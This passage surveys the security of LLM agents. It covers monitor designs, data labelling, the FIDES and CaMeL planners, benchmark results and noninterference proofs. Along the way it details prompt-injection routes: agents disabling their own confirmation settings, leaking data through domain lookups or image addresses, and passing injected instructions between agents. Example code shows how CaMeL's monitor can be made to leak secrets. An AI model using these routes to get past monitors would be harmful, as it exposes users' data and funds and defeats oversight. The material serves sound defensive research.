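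The theorem limits the damage a hostile model can do, but it does not guarantee that the payments are correct. The model could pay a genuine invoice twice, or spend the whole $10,000 on goods that nobody ordered. Ten payments of exactly $1,000 would avoid the confirmation screen, which appears only above that amount. The money goes to listed suppliers, so a stranger would gain little, but a dishonest supplier could gain a lot. The company can choose the cap knowing that it cannot lose more than that through this tool in a month. Similarly, the rule about email recipients leaves the text of each message to the model unless the monitor also tracks labels on data.

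An assistant that did nothing would satisfy the theorem. Kravchenko and colleagues measured how much usefulness a safe system can lose. With one of their test models, the full version of APPA completed about 88% of a set of office tasks. It completed 35.0% without the feature that shows a blocked agent which permitted routes remain, and 56.5% when they instead removed its ability to read risky material in a separate, disposable conversation. No attack succeeded against any of these versions, so a security score alone would not have distinguished them.

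### What recent designs trust and promise

APPA's trusted computing base contains the monitor, the descriptions of what each tool does, the approvers who can grant exceptions, and the code that cleans or converts data, but not the model. The monitor checks each call before it runs and checks the result before it enters the conversation. The check before the call accounts for what the tool is about to read. In one of Kravchenko and colleagues' test cases, a single tool reads a confidential legal packet and emails it to an outside lawyer. A monitor that considered only what the agent had already read would allow the call and detect the confidential material only after the email was sent.

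The main theorem is that a call that fails a requirement runs only if an approval covers exactly that call, and that each approval can be used only once. This holds even if an attacker controls the model's entire prompt. An approver may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model, but it can approve only calls within a mandate the company registered in advance.

Suppose the office assistant's approver is a second model, with a mandate to approve payments of up to $2,000 to listed suppliers. No output of either model can then lead to an exception above $2,000. The system still relies on the second model's judgement to decide whether a particular $1,500 payment should be approved.

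Agent libOS is for agents that change after deployment, for example by installing new skills, writing their own tools or starting further agents. An operation is allowed only if all four conditions hold: the agent has permission for that operation on that resource, the limits of the current task allow it, a rule or a person approves it, and enough budget remains. A person's approval therefore does not make up for a missing permission. Zhang's central principle is that a new tool lets an agent make new requests but gives it no new permission over anything that already exists.

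Zhang states such principles precisely and tests them, but does not prove them. In 33 scripted tasks, none of the 119 effects that the full system carried out was unauthorised. With a simple wrapper around the tools, 20 of 29 were unauthorised. The scripts test the checks rather than a model's judgement, which suits a claim about all models, but they cover only the attempts that somebody thought of. The trusted computing base is also large, and includes the Python interpreter, the database, the operating system, the code behind each tool and the people who approve requests.

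Hempel and colleagues name far fewer trusted parts for KAIROS, their virtual-machine monitor. KAIROS guarantees that every effect passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before release, and that refused effects stay invisible outside. These three confinement guarantees hold whatever the monitor decides, so they don't restrict which effects it releases, and a monitor that released everything would satisfy all three. They establish Anderson's requirement that the monitor always be invoked, but a guarantee about payments also needs a policy that the monitor enforces. KAIROS lets the operator write rules that forbid an effect outright, and its judge, which is usually a language model, cannot override them. Such a rule gives a universal guarantee as long as the monitor can recognise every effect the rule is meant to forbid. Hempel and colleagues used no such rules in their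 tests, because a rule written with knowledge of an attack would block it by construction.

The guarantee about irreversible effects lets the monitor postpone difficult decisions. KAIROS applies file changes to a copy that only the agent sees, and it can hold some outgoing requests while the agent continues with a stand-in reply. Hempel and colleagues describe a coding agent that follows an attacker's online guide and installs a script that runs whenever the agent saves a version of the code. Legitimate projects use such scripts, so the monitor holds the change instead of refusing it. When the script later runs and tries to send out the user's private key, the monitor refuses the request, and the judge now has the evidence to discard the script. If the agent needs the real answer to a request before it can continue, the monitor must decide immediately.

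| Design | Main trusted parts | Promise for every model output | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPA, by Kravchenko and colleagues | Monitor, tool descriptions, approvers, data-conversion code | A call that fails a requirement runs only with a single-use approval within a registered mandate | Written proofs about an abstract model of the system, and tests |
| Agent libOS, by Zhang | Runtime, tool code, human approvers, Python, database, operating system | New tools and skills bring no new permissions over existing resources | Tests |
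| KAIROS, by Hempel and colleagues | Isolation layer, monitor, host machine | The three confinement guarantees | A short argument from the definition of the monitor, and tests |

None of the three comes with a demonstration that its implementation corresponds to its design, which Anderson wanted. Kravchenko and colleagues assume that their monitor's code is correct. Hempel and colleagues assume that theirs is tamperproof and small, although it relies on virtual-machine software, several file-system layers and a proxy that decrypts network traffic. Zheng and Yang report a trusted core of about 1,500 lines for their prototype. One person could read that much code, but the prototype's security also depends on signing keys, directories and the services that carry out the actions.

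### Choosing where to check

The level at which a monitor watches an agent affects what the monitor can miss and what it can interpret. For example, an assistant that pays invoices through a bank's website acts on the screen by clicking at a certain position. Whether the click pays anyone depends on the open page, which an attacker may have influenced.

The click also makes the browser send an HTTP request to the bank's web server. Together with earlier requests, it determines the account and the amount. A script that paid without clicking would also have to send requests, so checking requests covers both cases. But the monitor has to decrypt the traffic and parse the bank's format, and someone has to update the monitor whenever that format changes.

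A call to a "pay invoice" tool specifies the account and amount directly, so its meaning is clear. A check on such calls covers only payments made through the tool.

KAIROS works at the level of file and network operations, so its rules can refer only to a path or destination and the data involved, while a rule about tools can refer to a particular operation and the role of each argument. Hempel and colleagues call this difficulty a semantic gap. When the operator cannot express a rule in terms of paths, destinations and data, the decision goes to the judge.

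The attack figures for KAIROS come from tests without this difficulty. AgentDojo simulates its tools inside the test program, so there was no machine boundary to monitor. Hempel and colleagues wrote an adapter that turned each named tool call into an event, and their policy specified which argument was the destination. The 2.7% attack success rate therefore does not show how well the policy would work on raw file and network operations.

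A designer can combine levels. For example, the office assistant could run on a machine with no route to the bank, and only the monitor could hold the bank password. This isolation ensures that every payment goes through the payment tool, where a check can read the named fields of the tool call.

A check at the right level can still fail if something changes the action afterwards. In an example from Zheng and Yang, a monitor approves a transfer to a merchant under a short name, and a later component translates the name into an attacker's bank account. The action is still a transfer, so a list of permitted tools does not catch the substitution. A signature on the component's output would show only which component produced it. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* requires the step from approved action to real effect to be deterministic, but a component that always substitutes the attacker's account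 meets that requirement.

Zheng and Yang solve this by requiring a signed directory entry that links the name to the account, and by checking the entry independently of the component that did the translation. The directory is then part of the TCB, because the checker cannot verify that the entries are true. The office assistant can avoid the translation if its supplier list contains account numbers and the monitor compares them with the destination account immediately before the transfer.

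### Two flaws in coding agents

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger described flaws in two widely used coding agents. Each flaw violated one of Anderson's requirements, and the agents' makers have since fixed them.

GitHub Copilot in Visual Studio Code normally asked the user before running a command, but it could change project files without asking. One of those files could contain a setting that turned off the confirmations. An injected instruction could therefore make the agent change that setting and then run commands without asking (CVE-2025-53773). The confirmation check itself worked, but it was not tamperproof because the agent could change the settings that controlled it.

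The remedy is to keep the policy where the agent cannot change it. In KAIROS, the policy and the monitor are both outside the agent's virtual machine. For the office assistant, the supplier list must not be a spreadsheet that the assistant can edit or that another program updates automatically from incoming email.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a list of commands that it ran without confirmation because they seemed harmless. Some of them could contact other computers, for example by looking up a domain name. A lookup sends the name to whoever runs the server responsible for it, so an injected instruction could make the agent leak private data by including it in the name (CVE-2025-55284). The confirmation system checked the command but not the message that the command sent, so complete mediation failed even though the agent had not bypassed the system.

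Zheng and Yang argue that mediation has to cover a type of effect rather than a single named tool, since email, a web request, a browser and a command line can all send out the same data. Zhang similarly warns that Git, a version-control program, has so many options and settings that an agent free to choose its arguments can indirectly select what code runs or where data goes, even if a wrapper blocks the obvious options. Agent libOS therefore offers a fixed set of Git operations and does not let the agent supply arbitrary arguments or addresses. Zhang acknowledges that an agent with separate permission to run general programs could bypass this protection by starting Git that way.

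The office assistant has no command line, but it could have a similar flaw if its window displays images in replies. The model could write an image address that contains text from the mailbox, and the window would send that address to the attacker's server to load the image, without a tool call. The designer can prevent this by showing replies as plain text, or by making the monitor check every address before the window loads anything from it.

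## Labelling data by source and controlling where it flows

The supplier list and the monthly cap limit where the assistant's money can go, but a monitor that checks only the call can't distinguish a payment the user requested from one prompted by a stranger's email. It also can't detect whether an outgoing message contains something the recipient should not see. Both checks depend on where the data came from, so the program has to track that. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, updates them as the program combines data, and blocks flows that the labels forbid. Dorothy Denning published the lattice model behind it in 1976, and it has since been applied to agents.

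### Lattices of labels

An integrity label records whether untrusted parties could have influenced a piece of data. The simplest version has two values, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), with T ⊑ U, where ⊑ means "may flow to". Trusted data may go anywhere that accepts untrusted data, but untrusted data may not go where trusted data is required.

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data. Two labels, public and secret, are enough for some purposes, but an office needs labels that are sets of permitted readers. A smaller set is more restrictive, so *R*₁ ⊑ *R*₂ if everyone in *R*₂ is also in *R*₁.

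The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. An ordered set of labels in which every pair has a join is, loosely speaking, a lattice. The join of two integrity labels is U if either of them is U. The join of two sets of readers is their intersection, because a person may read a text derived from two sources only if they may read both sources. Each element of the product of the two lattices pairs an integrity label with a set of readers, and the program joins each part separately.

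Suppose the assistant writes a note using the company's supplier list and an email from a supplier called Acme. The list is trusted, and the user, the accountant and the manager may read it. The email is untrusted, and its permitted readers are its sender and recipient. The note's label is then

(T, {user, accountant, manager}) ⊔ (U, {user, Acme}) = (U, {user}).

Only the user may read the note, since everyone else lacks permission for one of its two sources.

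### How one email blocks later payments

When ordinary code adds two numbers, a tracker can determine exactly which inputs the result depends on. Nobody can do this reliably for a language model, because any part of the conversation may affect any token of the response. Costa and colleagues therefore conservatively label each response with the join of the labels of everything the model read, including the tool descriptions.

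Suppose the user writes, "Check whether the trade newsletter has arrived, then pay Acme $400." The request is trusted. The mailbox search returns an untrusted email, and the program appends it to the conversation. Every later response is untrusted, including the proposal to pay Acme, so a monitor that accepts payments only from trusted conversations blocks the payment. The monitor cannot determine that the payment came from the user's request rather than the newsletter. If the assistant had paid first and searched afterwards, both steps would have worked.

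Reading more data cannot clear a refusal that a label caused, because joining labels never makes the result less restrictive. Kravchenko and colleagues prove for their APPA monitor that a conversation's label is always the starting label combined with the labels of all the results admitted so far, regardless of their order. For example, an assistant that begins a conversation by reading the mail cannot make payments for the rest of that conversation.

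One way to relax the rule is to look for a subset of the messages that leads to a similar response, then regenerate the response from that subset alone. The new response needs only the subset's label. Costa and colleagues mention this method, but their own solution is to keep untrusted text out of the conversation.

### Variables and a quarantined model

The remedy builds on a design for assistants that act on private data, proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023). Willison imagined a user asking an assistant to update a to-do list from a colleague's latest email, and a stranger sending an email that tells the assistant to delete every email. In this design, a privileged model decides which tools to call but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text, but it has no tools and only returns values.

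FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, adds labels to this pattern. Suppose the user asks it to summarize this week's emails from Acme and send the summary to the accountant.

1. The planner's model proposes a mailbox search, and the program runs it.
2. The program compares the label of each field in the result with the label of the conversation. It leaves trusted fields, such as a date the mail server generated, in view. It moves each subject and body into its own memory, together with the label, and puts a variable name such as `email_0.body` in the conversation instead.
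3. The planner's model sees only the names. It proposes that the quarantined model summarise `email_0.body`.
4. The program looks up the text, runs the quarantined model in a separate conversation, and stores the answer as `summary_0`. The answer's label is the join of the labels of everything that went into the query.
5. The planner's model proposes sending `summary_0` to the accountant. The program looks up the text and its label, checks the policy, and sends the message if the policy allows it.

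The planner's conversation is still trusted at the end, so the user can then request a payment. An instruction hidden in one of the emails could spoil the summary, for example by making it empty, but it could not make the planner call another tool.

The planner can also fix the form of the quarantined model's answer, such as a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a record with set fields. The sampling software then permits only tokens that fit that form. FIDES can include the answer's type in its label, which lets a policy treat an untrusted yes or no differently from untrusted free text. The planner can also inspect a variable, but this adds the variable's contents to the conversation and raises the conversation's label.

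### Two policies for the office assistant

With variables, a call and its arguments can have different labels. The call takes the label of the conversation in which the model proposed it, while an argument passed by name keeps its own label. Costa and colleagues define two policies in these terms:

- **Trusted context:** a consequential action, such as a payment, may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted.
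- **Permitted readers:** a call that sends data may run only if every recipient is one of the data's permitted readers.

The results for the office assistant are as follows.

| Proposed call | Trusted context | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Acme $400, as the user's request specifies, with no email in the conversation | Allow | Does not apply |
| Make the same payment after an email has entered the conversation | Refuse | Does not apply |
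| Pay Acme an amount that the quarantined model found in an invoice | Refuse | Does not apply |
| Forward the manager's budget email to a stranger, following an injected instruction | Refuse | Refuse |
| Send Acme a summary of its own emails, following an injected instruction | Refuse | Allow |
| Send the accountant a summary of Acme's emails, as the user asked | Refuse | Refuse |

The fifth row shows that the reader policy alone does not stop prompt injection, although it limits what an injection can reveal. The last row is a problem because it is the harmless task from the previous example, but the body of the message is untrusted and the accountant was not a recipient of Acme's emails.

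Costa and colleagues used looser versions in their tests. They let the agent send an email either if the recipients were permitted readers and the message contained no untrusted link, or if the call came from a trusted conversation. The second option amounts to declassification, deliberately relabelling secret data as readable by more people. Untrusted text can't trigger it, so the attacker can't choose what to release. For payments, they checked only the label of the call and ignored the labels of its arguments.

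The looser payment rule would be too weak for the office assistant. If the quarantined model copied an account number from a fraudulent invoice, the rule would allow the payment because the planner had proposed it in a trusted conversation. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of these policies that lets the designer specify which arguments must be trusted. The designer could require the account number to come from the supplier list but allow the amount to come from an invoice. The monthly cap and the confirmation screen would limit the damage from a false amount.

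The trusted-context policy gives a universal guarantee that, whatever either model outputs, the program makes a payment only if no untrusted text has entered the planner's conversation. This assumes that the labels are right and the code tracking them works, so both belong to the TCB. The policy limits what can influence a payment, but the planner's model could still misread the user's request, or contain a backdoor, and propose a bad payment in a conversation containing only trusted text. Costa and colleagues assume that the model is trusted, which is one reason to keep the supplier list and the cap as well.

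### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

How much these policies cost depends on what the user wants done. Let *A*(*d*) be the set of action sequences that complete a task when the stored data is *d*. Costa and colleagues define a task as data-independent if a single sequence works for all the data the agent might find:

⋂ *A*(*d*) ≠ ∅, where the intersection runs over every possible *d*.

Summarising Acme's emails for the accountant is data-independent, since the planner can search, query and send without knowing what the emails contain. The task "If Acme has sent an invoice, pay it, and otherwise send a reminder" is data-dependent, because the calls it requires depend on whether the mailbox contains an invoice from Acme.

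FIDES can handle that second task with a typed answer. The planner queries the quarantined model about whether there is an invoice, accepts only yes or no, then inspects the answer and chooses the next call. Inspecting the answer technically makes the conversation untrusted, so the policy needs an exception for conversations whose only untrusted data is a yes or no. This exception is a form of endorsement, the deliberate relabelling of untrusted data as trusted. Costa and colleagues consider a single yes or no unlikely to cause an injection, although whoever wrote the emails still influences one bit of the decision.

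Some tasks don't fit into a typed answer. For example, "Do what the accountant asks in her latest email" requires the planner to read free text and follow it, which is what an attacker wants. The policy can't distinguish the accountant's email from a forgery unless something outside the model authenticates the message.

### What explicit secrecy covers

The formal confidentiality property that Costa and colleagues use is explicit secrecy. Divide the stored data into a public and a secret part, and write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if two versions of the data have the same public part. Run the agent on *d*₁ and record the steps it takes. Let *g* be the combined effect of those steps, held fixed, on any stored data. Explicit secrecy requires, for every partial run, that

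if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then *g*(*d*₁) ≈ *g*(*d*₂).

Once the steps are fixed, changing the secret data must not change anything public. Suppose the mailbox is secret and mail to strangers counts as public. A step that forwards the first message in the mailbox to a stranger violates this condition, because a different first message would produce different outgoing mail. A step that sends the stranger the words "Thank you" satisfies it.

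Suppose the assistant sends "Thank you" only if the mailbox mentions a merger. The stranger can learn about the merger from whether the message arrives, yet explicit secrecy still holds, because *g* describes what the steps do, not why the agent took them. Costa and colleagues deliberately accept this gap. They argue that noninterference, the stronger property that secrets make no difference to what an outsider sees, would essentially forbid such agents from taking publicly visible actions after any step that might read a secret. Their model also excludes what an observer could learn from timing or network packet sizes.

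The definition also assumes the model is deterministic, so that each version of the data leads to exactly one run. With random sampling, a secret may change only the probability of an action, and comparing the effects of a single sequence of steps cannot detect that.

### FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark

Most tests of these designs use the benchmark that *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The tasks take place in a simulated office workspace, bank, travel service and Slack workspace. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), which ran 13 models on the benchmark, explains that each episode pairs a user's task with an attacker's task. The benchmark determines whether the attack succeeded from the final state of the environment and the tool calls.

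Costa and colleagues combined every user task with every injection task in the same environment. They used injected text written as if the attacker knew which tools the agent had. The table gives their results with GPT-4o over five runs. The injection counts exclude cases that they checked by hand and judged not to be real successes. The completion rates are averages over the four environments, measured without attacks.

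| Planner | Injections, no policy checks | Injections, with checks | Tasks completed, no checks | Tasks completed, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 | 84% | 42% |
| Variables only, never inspected | 0 | 0 | 47% | 46% |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 | 61% | 50% |

Without policy checks, FIDES did about as well against injections as a filter that asks the model to discard unneeded tools at the start. The filter let 20 injections through. The unchecked FIDES planner could still inspect a malicious email and act on it. With checks, even the basic planner resisted every attack, so the advantage of FIDES over simple labelling was that it completed more tasks. This advantage grew with OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, with which FIDES completed 61% of tasks and the basic planner 44%. Without protection, the basic planner using o1 completed 84%.

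The gain was uneven. In the travel environment, GPT-4o completed 73% of tasks with the basic planner and checks, but only 41% with FIDES. Many travel tools are allowed to run in an untrusted conversation, so labels limited the basic planner little, while GPT-4o often mishandled the variables that FIDES uses. With o1 the gap narrowed, to 75% for the basic planner and 68% for FIDES. The completion rates also include some luck, because the planner that never inspects a variable sometimes recommended the right hotel without having seen any ratings.

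The zeros in the table are weaker evidence of security than they seem. AgentDojo has no labels of its own, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is cautious in one respect, because every email body becomes untrusted if any attack uses one. But it also guarantees that every attack in the benchmark comes through a correctly labelled field. The test shows that the tracking and the policies work when the labels are right, but a company labelling its own mailbox has no list of future attacks to work from.

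Costa and colleagues also did not count injections that only change what the user reads, such as one that makes the agent praise a particular hotel. For the office assistant, the equivalent might be a summary that says Acme has a new bank account and asks the user to update the supplier list. FIDES would correctly label that text as untrusted, but the user would have to notice the label and act on it.

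Results also depend on the mix of tasks. Costa and colleagues classify only 5% of the workspace tasks as data-dependent, compared with about 43% of those in banking and Slack. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES fails many of these by design. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, whose tasks are longer, require more planning along the way and include helpful instructions from third parties. Strict labelling would probably reduce task completion more on tasks like these than it does on AgentDojo.

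### CaMeL and plans written in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2025, takes the dual-model pattern further by having the planning model write a complete program before the agent reads any data. According to Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, the planning model sees only the user's request and trusted information about the tools and environment. For the office assistant, it might write:

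```
bill   = read_email("latest invoice from Acme")
amount = quarantined_model("total due in dollars", bill)
if amount <= 1000:
    pay_invoice(supplier_list["Acme"], amount)
```

An interpreter then runs the program, using the quarantined model for any reading the program requires. The interpreter records which data each value depends on and labels the value with its origin and permitted readers. These labels are called capabilities, and the interpreter checks them against a policy before each tool call.

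A malicious invoice can change `amount`, and so determine whether the payment happens, but it cannot add a line to the program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, after a similar property of ordinary software. The policy checks must handle false values in an otherwise legitimate plan.

FIDES chooses one step at a time and can inspect a variable if it takes on a more restrictive label. CaMeL can only follow branches that the planning model included in advance, so it can't take steps that nobody could foresee before opening an email.

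*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) points out that CaMeL has no proof that its tracking is sound, and shows that secrets can leak through branches the program does not take and through repeated runs after a refusal. It also reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL could complete. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that CaMeL's policies apply to one tool call at a time, and that it has no language for stating properties of a whole run, such as the assistant's monthly cap.

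The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent delegates work to a database agent and a notification agent, each running CaMeL with GPT-5.2. They asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack, and planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The delegating agent and the database agent treated the database's contents as untrusted and kept to their plans. The delegating agent then included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the notification agent. The notification agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, and wrote a program that also sent the email.

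Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off the data policies to isolate this failure. They propose sending trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels, and passing the labels along with the values. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent individually, and 0.0% with the separate channels. The drop from 0.2% is tiny, but the system without separate channels has no control-flow guarantee, and an attacker who knows this can target the boundary between agents.

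### Reducing the need for approvals

If label checks block too many actions, users will be tempted to turn them off. Kravchenko and colleagues let APPA read risky material in a disposable branch of the conversation. The branch starts as a copy of the main conversation, and its label rises when it reads an untrusted email. The program then discards the branch and returns only a value in a predetermined format, such as a choice from a short list. The main conversation keeps its old label. A manipulated branch can still pick the wrong item, so the company has to decide explicitly whether to treat the returned value as trusted.

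Labelling every tool takes work, so the system also allows tools without labels. Such a tool returns data of unknown status, which the agent may carry until a check requires its label. A registered procedure must then supply one, and if none can, the monitor refuses the call.

Kolluri and colleagues examine how much human attention agents need. Many commercial agents ask a person to approve every consequential action, but earlier studies compared an agent with labels that got no human help to an unprotected agent that in practice would have needed a great deal. They argue that a fairer measure is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most *k* approvals, where an agent with labels asks for approval only when a call fails the policy.

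Their agent, Prudentia, runs on top of FIDES. It tells the planner's model what the labels and policies are, and requires the model to explain why it needs to inspect a variable before doing so. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. With GPT-5 on AgentDojo, the results were:

| Agent | Tasks completed with no approval | Approvals needed, over all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 35.1% | 52.0 |
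| Labels without variables | 43.4% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 7.3 |

The method depends on a capable model. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without approval, while FIDES completed 50.3%. Prudentia also uses more computation. Kolluri and colleagues estimate that it costs an average of 3.9 cents per banking task with GPT-4o, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for labels without variables.

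These figures come from runs without attacks and assume that a person would approve every request, so they measure how often the agent asks for approval but don't test how well people judge the requests. Much of Prudentia's advantage on data-dependent tasks comes from choosing between endorsement and separate approvals. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential call, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. This may be better because someone faced with ten requests in a row may stop reading them. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job to the email, a single endorsement makes that job trusted too, whereas separate approvals would at least show the user that call before it ran.

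## Proving noninterference when the model's answers are random

Explicit secrecy, the property behind FIDES, allows the assistant to reveal a secret merger by choosing whether to send a message. Noninterference forbids this because it requires that hidden inputs not affect what an observer sees. The same definition covers integrity. If untrusted email is the hidden input and the observer sees only payments, noninterference means that no untrusted email can influence a payment.

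A violation of noninterference is a difference between runs, so a monitor cannot detect one by watching a single run. By contrast, a payment to an unlisted account breaks the policy in the run where it happens. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, proves that a central component can keep several agents within a shared budget whatever responses an oracle supplies. The theorem applies to each run separately and does not cover the confidentiality of the system's log.

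To enforce noninterference, software has to track how secrets affect the choice of action as well as the data. CaMeL's interpreter is designed to do this, but Garby and colleagues found two leaks in it.

### Two leaks in CaMeL

CaMeL's interpreter keeps a program-counter label, which joins the labels of all the conditions that led the program to the current line. Inside `if merger:` this label is secret, so the interpreter refuses to send mail to a stranger from there. A program can avoid the refusal by changing a variable first and sending the mail later. Adapted to the office assistant, the example from Garby and colleagues could look like this:

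```
tmp  = True
leak = True
if merger: tmp = False
if tmp:    leak = False
if leak:   send_email("stranger@example.com", "yes")
```

The interpreter updates a variable's label only when it assigns a value to that variable.

| Line | If the mailbox mentions a merger | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| `if merger` | `tmp` becomes False and secret | `tmp` stays True and public |
| `if tmp` | `leak` stays True and public | `leak` becomes False and public |
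| `if leak` | The program sends the email | The program sends nothing |

In both runs `leak` has a public label, yet its value reveals the secret. A program can repeat this for every bit of a secret. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974. An interpreter could prevent it by stopping the first run at `tmp = False`, where the program changes a public variable while the program-counter label is secret, but CaMeL's lacks this check.

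An attacker's email can't add these lines to a CaMeL program, because the planning model writes the program before the agent reads any mail. The leak still matters if the planning model has a backdoor or happens to write code like this. A universal guarantee would have to cover both cases.

The second leak is outside the interpreter. CaMeL runs it inside an ordinary Python loop that tries again after a failure, and nothing tracks labels in that loop. A secret can escape as follows:

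1. A program attempts a forbidden action only if the bank balance is above $500,000.
2. The interpreter stops the program if it makes the attempt, and otherwise lets it finish.
3. The code outside the interpreter can observe which of these happened. This is one bit of information about the balance, and it has no label.
4. The next program starts with fresh labels and tests a new threshold, halfway through the range that remains.

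After 20 runs, a caller that chooses each program this way knows any balance up to about a million dollars to the nearest dollar, since 2²⁰ = 1,048,576. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL's designers acknowledge that information from failed attempts reaches later ones, and that they censor the error messages to reduce it, but no proof covers the censoring.

Garby and colleagues also noticed that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer string. A designer can fix each of these flaws separately, but only a proof about the whole interpreter can show that no others remain.

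### The LLMbda calculus

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents, based on the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions. Every value in it has a label. A program has one current conversation with the model, which also has a label, and the language has these operations for using it:

- **Send** adds a message to the conversation and joins the message's label to the conversation's label.
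- **Receive** draws a response from the model, reads it as code and runs it. The program-counter label is then the label of the conversation.
- **Fork** lets part of the program work on a temporary copy of the conversation, then restores the original.
- **Clear** empties the conversation.
- **Assert** stops the run unless a value's label permits a given flow.

An LLMbda programmer can implement a quarantined model in a few lines. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, uses it to give the model an email and a question about that email, and receives the answer. The answer is labeled untrusted, while the main conversation keeps its old label. CaMeL and FIDES build this separation into their architecture, but LLMbda lets the programmer arrange conversations in any way, and the theorem covers every arrangement.

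Programs in the language can't reassign variables, so Fenton's trick would have to use the conversation. Garby and colleagues tried this with a program that first sends the model a message saying that *x* is false. If a secret is true, the program then sends a second message to set *x* to true. Finally, it requests the value of *x*. When the secret is true, LLMbda stops the run at the second message because the program-counter label is secret and the conversation is public.

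Relabelling the conversation as secret at that point would not help. If the secret is false, the program never reaches the second message, so the conversation would stay public and the model's public answer would reveal the secret.

Stopping the run also leaks information, because this program finishes only if the secret is false. Most systems that track information flow accept a one-bit leak like this, since a stopped program cannot leak a second bit. The proof therefore has to allow for runs that don't finish.

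### Comparing distributions

Fix a program and an observer, and write *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂ if the observer cannot tell two versions of the stored data apart. Let μ₁(*q*) be the probability that the program finishes with visible outcome *q* when it starts from *d*₁, and let μ₂(*q*) be the same for *d*₂. Probabilistic noninterference requires that

if *d*₁ ≈ *d*₂, then μ₁(*q*) = μ₂(*q*) for every *q*.

The definition compares whole distributions because a single outcome may reveal very little. Suppose the assistant ends its replies with "Regards" 60% of the time if the mailbox mentions a merger and 50% of the time if it does not. One reply is weak evidence either way, but someone who receives a hundred replies can usually tell whether the mailbox mentions a merger.

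If some runs don't finish, the probabilities of the visible outcomes add up to less than 1. They form a subdistribution, which is a set of probabilities whose sum is at most 1. The missing probability, δ, is the probability that the program loops forever or that a label check stops it.

Termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference lets a secret affect whether the program finishes, but nothing else. It replaces "equal" with "compatible". Two subdistributions are compatible if there is a third one, ω, such that

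μ₁(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) and μ₂(*q*) ≤ ω(*q*) for every *q*, and ω adds up to at most 1.

In other words, letting more runs finish could make μ₁ and μ₂ equal without changing the outcome of any run that already finishes. The smallest possible ω takes the larger of μ₁(*q*) and μ₂(*q*) for each *q*, so the two are compatible exactly when these larger values add up to at most 1 over all *q*.

Suppose the model picks "Regards" or "Thanks" with equal probability. If the mailbox mentions a merger, a label check stops half of the runs in which the model picked "Thanks".

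| | "Regards" | "Thanks" | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| No merger | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Larger value | 0.50 | 0.50 | |

The larger values add up to 1, so the two rows are compatible, though not equal. In the earlier example, the assistant writes "Regards" 60% or 50% of the time and always finishes. The larger values there are 0.6 for "Regards" and 0.5 for the alternative, which add up to 1.1, so that program does not satisfy the definition.

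Garby and colleagues first tried a different definition, which compared probabilities among finished runs only. In the table, "Regards" makes up two thirds of the finished runs when there is a merger and half when there isn't. That definition would therefore reject a program in which the secret affects only whether the run finishes.

The new definition agrees with older ones in simpler cases. If a program always finishes, compatible distributions have to be equal. If the model is deterministic, the definition requires only that two runs have the same visible outcome when both finish. Smith and Alpízar proposed essentially the same condition in 2011 for programs that make random choices, though Garby and colleagues derived it differently.

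### How much can leak

A standard measure of the difference between two distributions is half the sum of the differences between their probabilities:

Δ = ½ Σ |μ₁(*q*) − μ₂(*q*)|.

For any two numbers, |*a* − *b*| = 2 max(*a*, *b*) − *a* − *b*. The finished runs have total probability 1 − δ₁ for *d*₁ and 1 − δ₂ for *d*₂, so

Δ = Σ max(μ₁(*q*), μ₂(*q*)) − ½(1 − δ₁) − ½(1 − δ₂).

If μ₁ and μ₂ are compatible, the first sum is at most 1. Therefore

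Δ ≤ ½(δ₁ + δ₂).

Δ is at most the average of the probabilities that a run fails to finish on the two versions of the data. In the table, Δ is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125, which equals the average of 0.25 and 0, so the bound can be exact. If at most one run in a thousand fails to finish on either version, Δ is at most 0.001.

This measure counts only finished outcomes. If a program stops when the mailbox mentions a merger and otherwise sends an email, anyone who expects the email learns of the mention when none arrives. The bound also covers only a single run, so a loop outside the language that starts new runs could collect one bit from each.

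### Skipping the hidden computation

To prove that the two distributions are compatible, Garby and colleagues need a suitable ω. They get one by defining a second way to run a program. It follows the normal rules until a label becomes one the observer may not see, then skips that computation and continues with an empty value in its place.

Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the results of running the program this way on *d*₁ and *d*₂. The proof establishes three facts:

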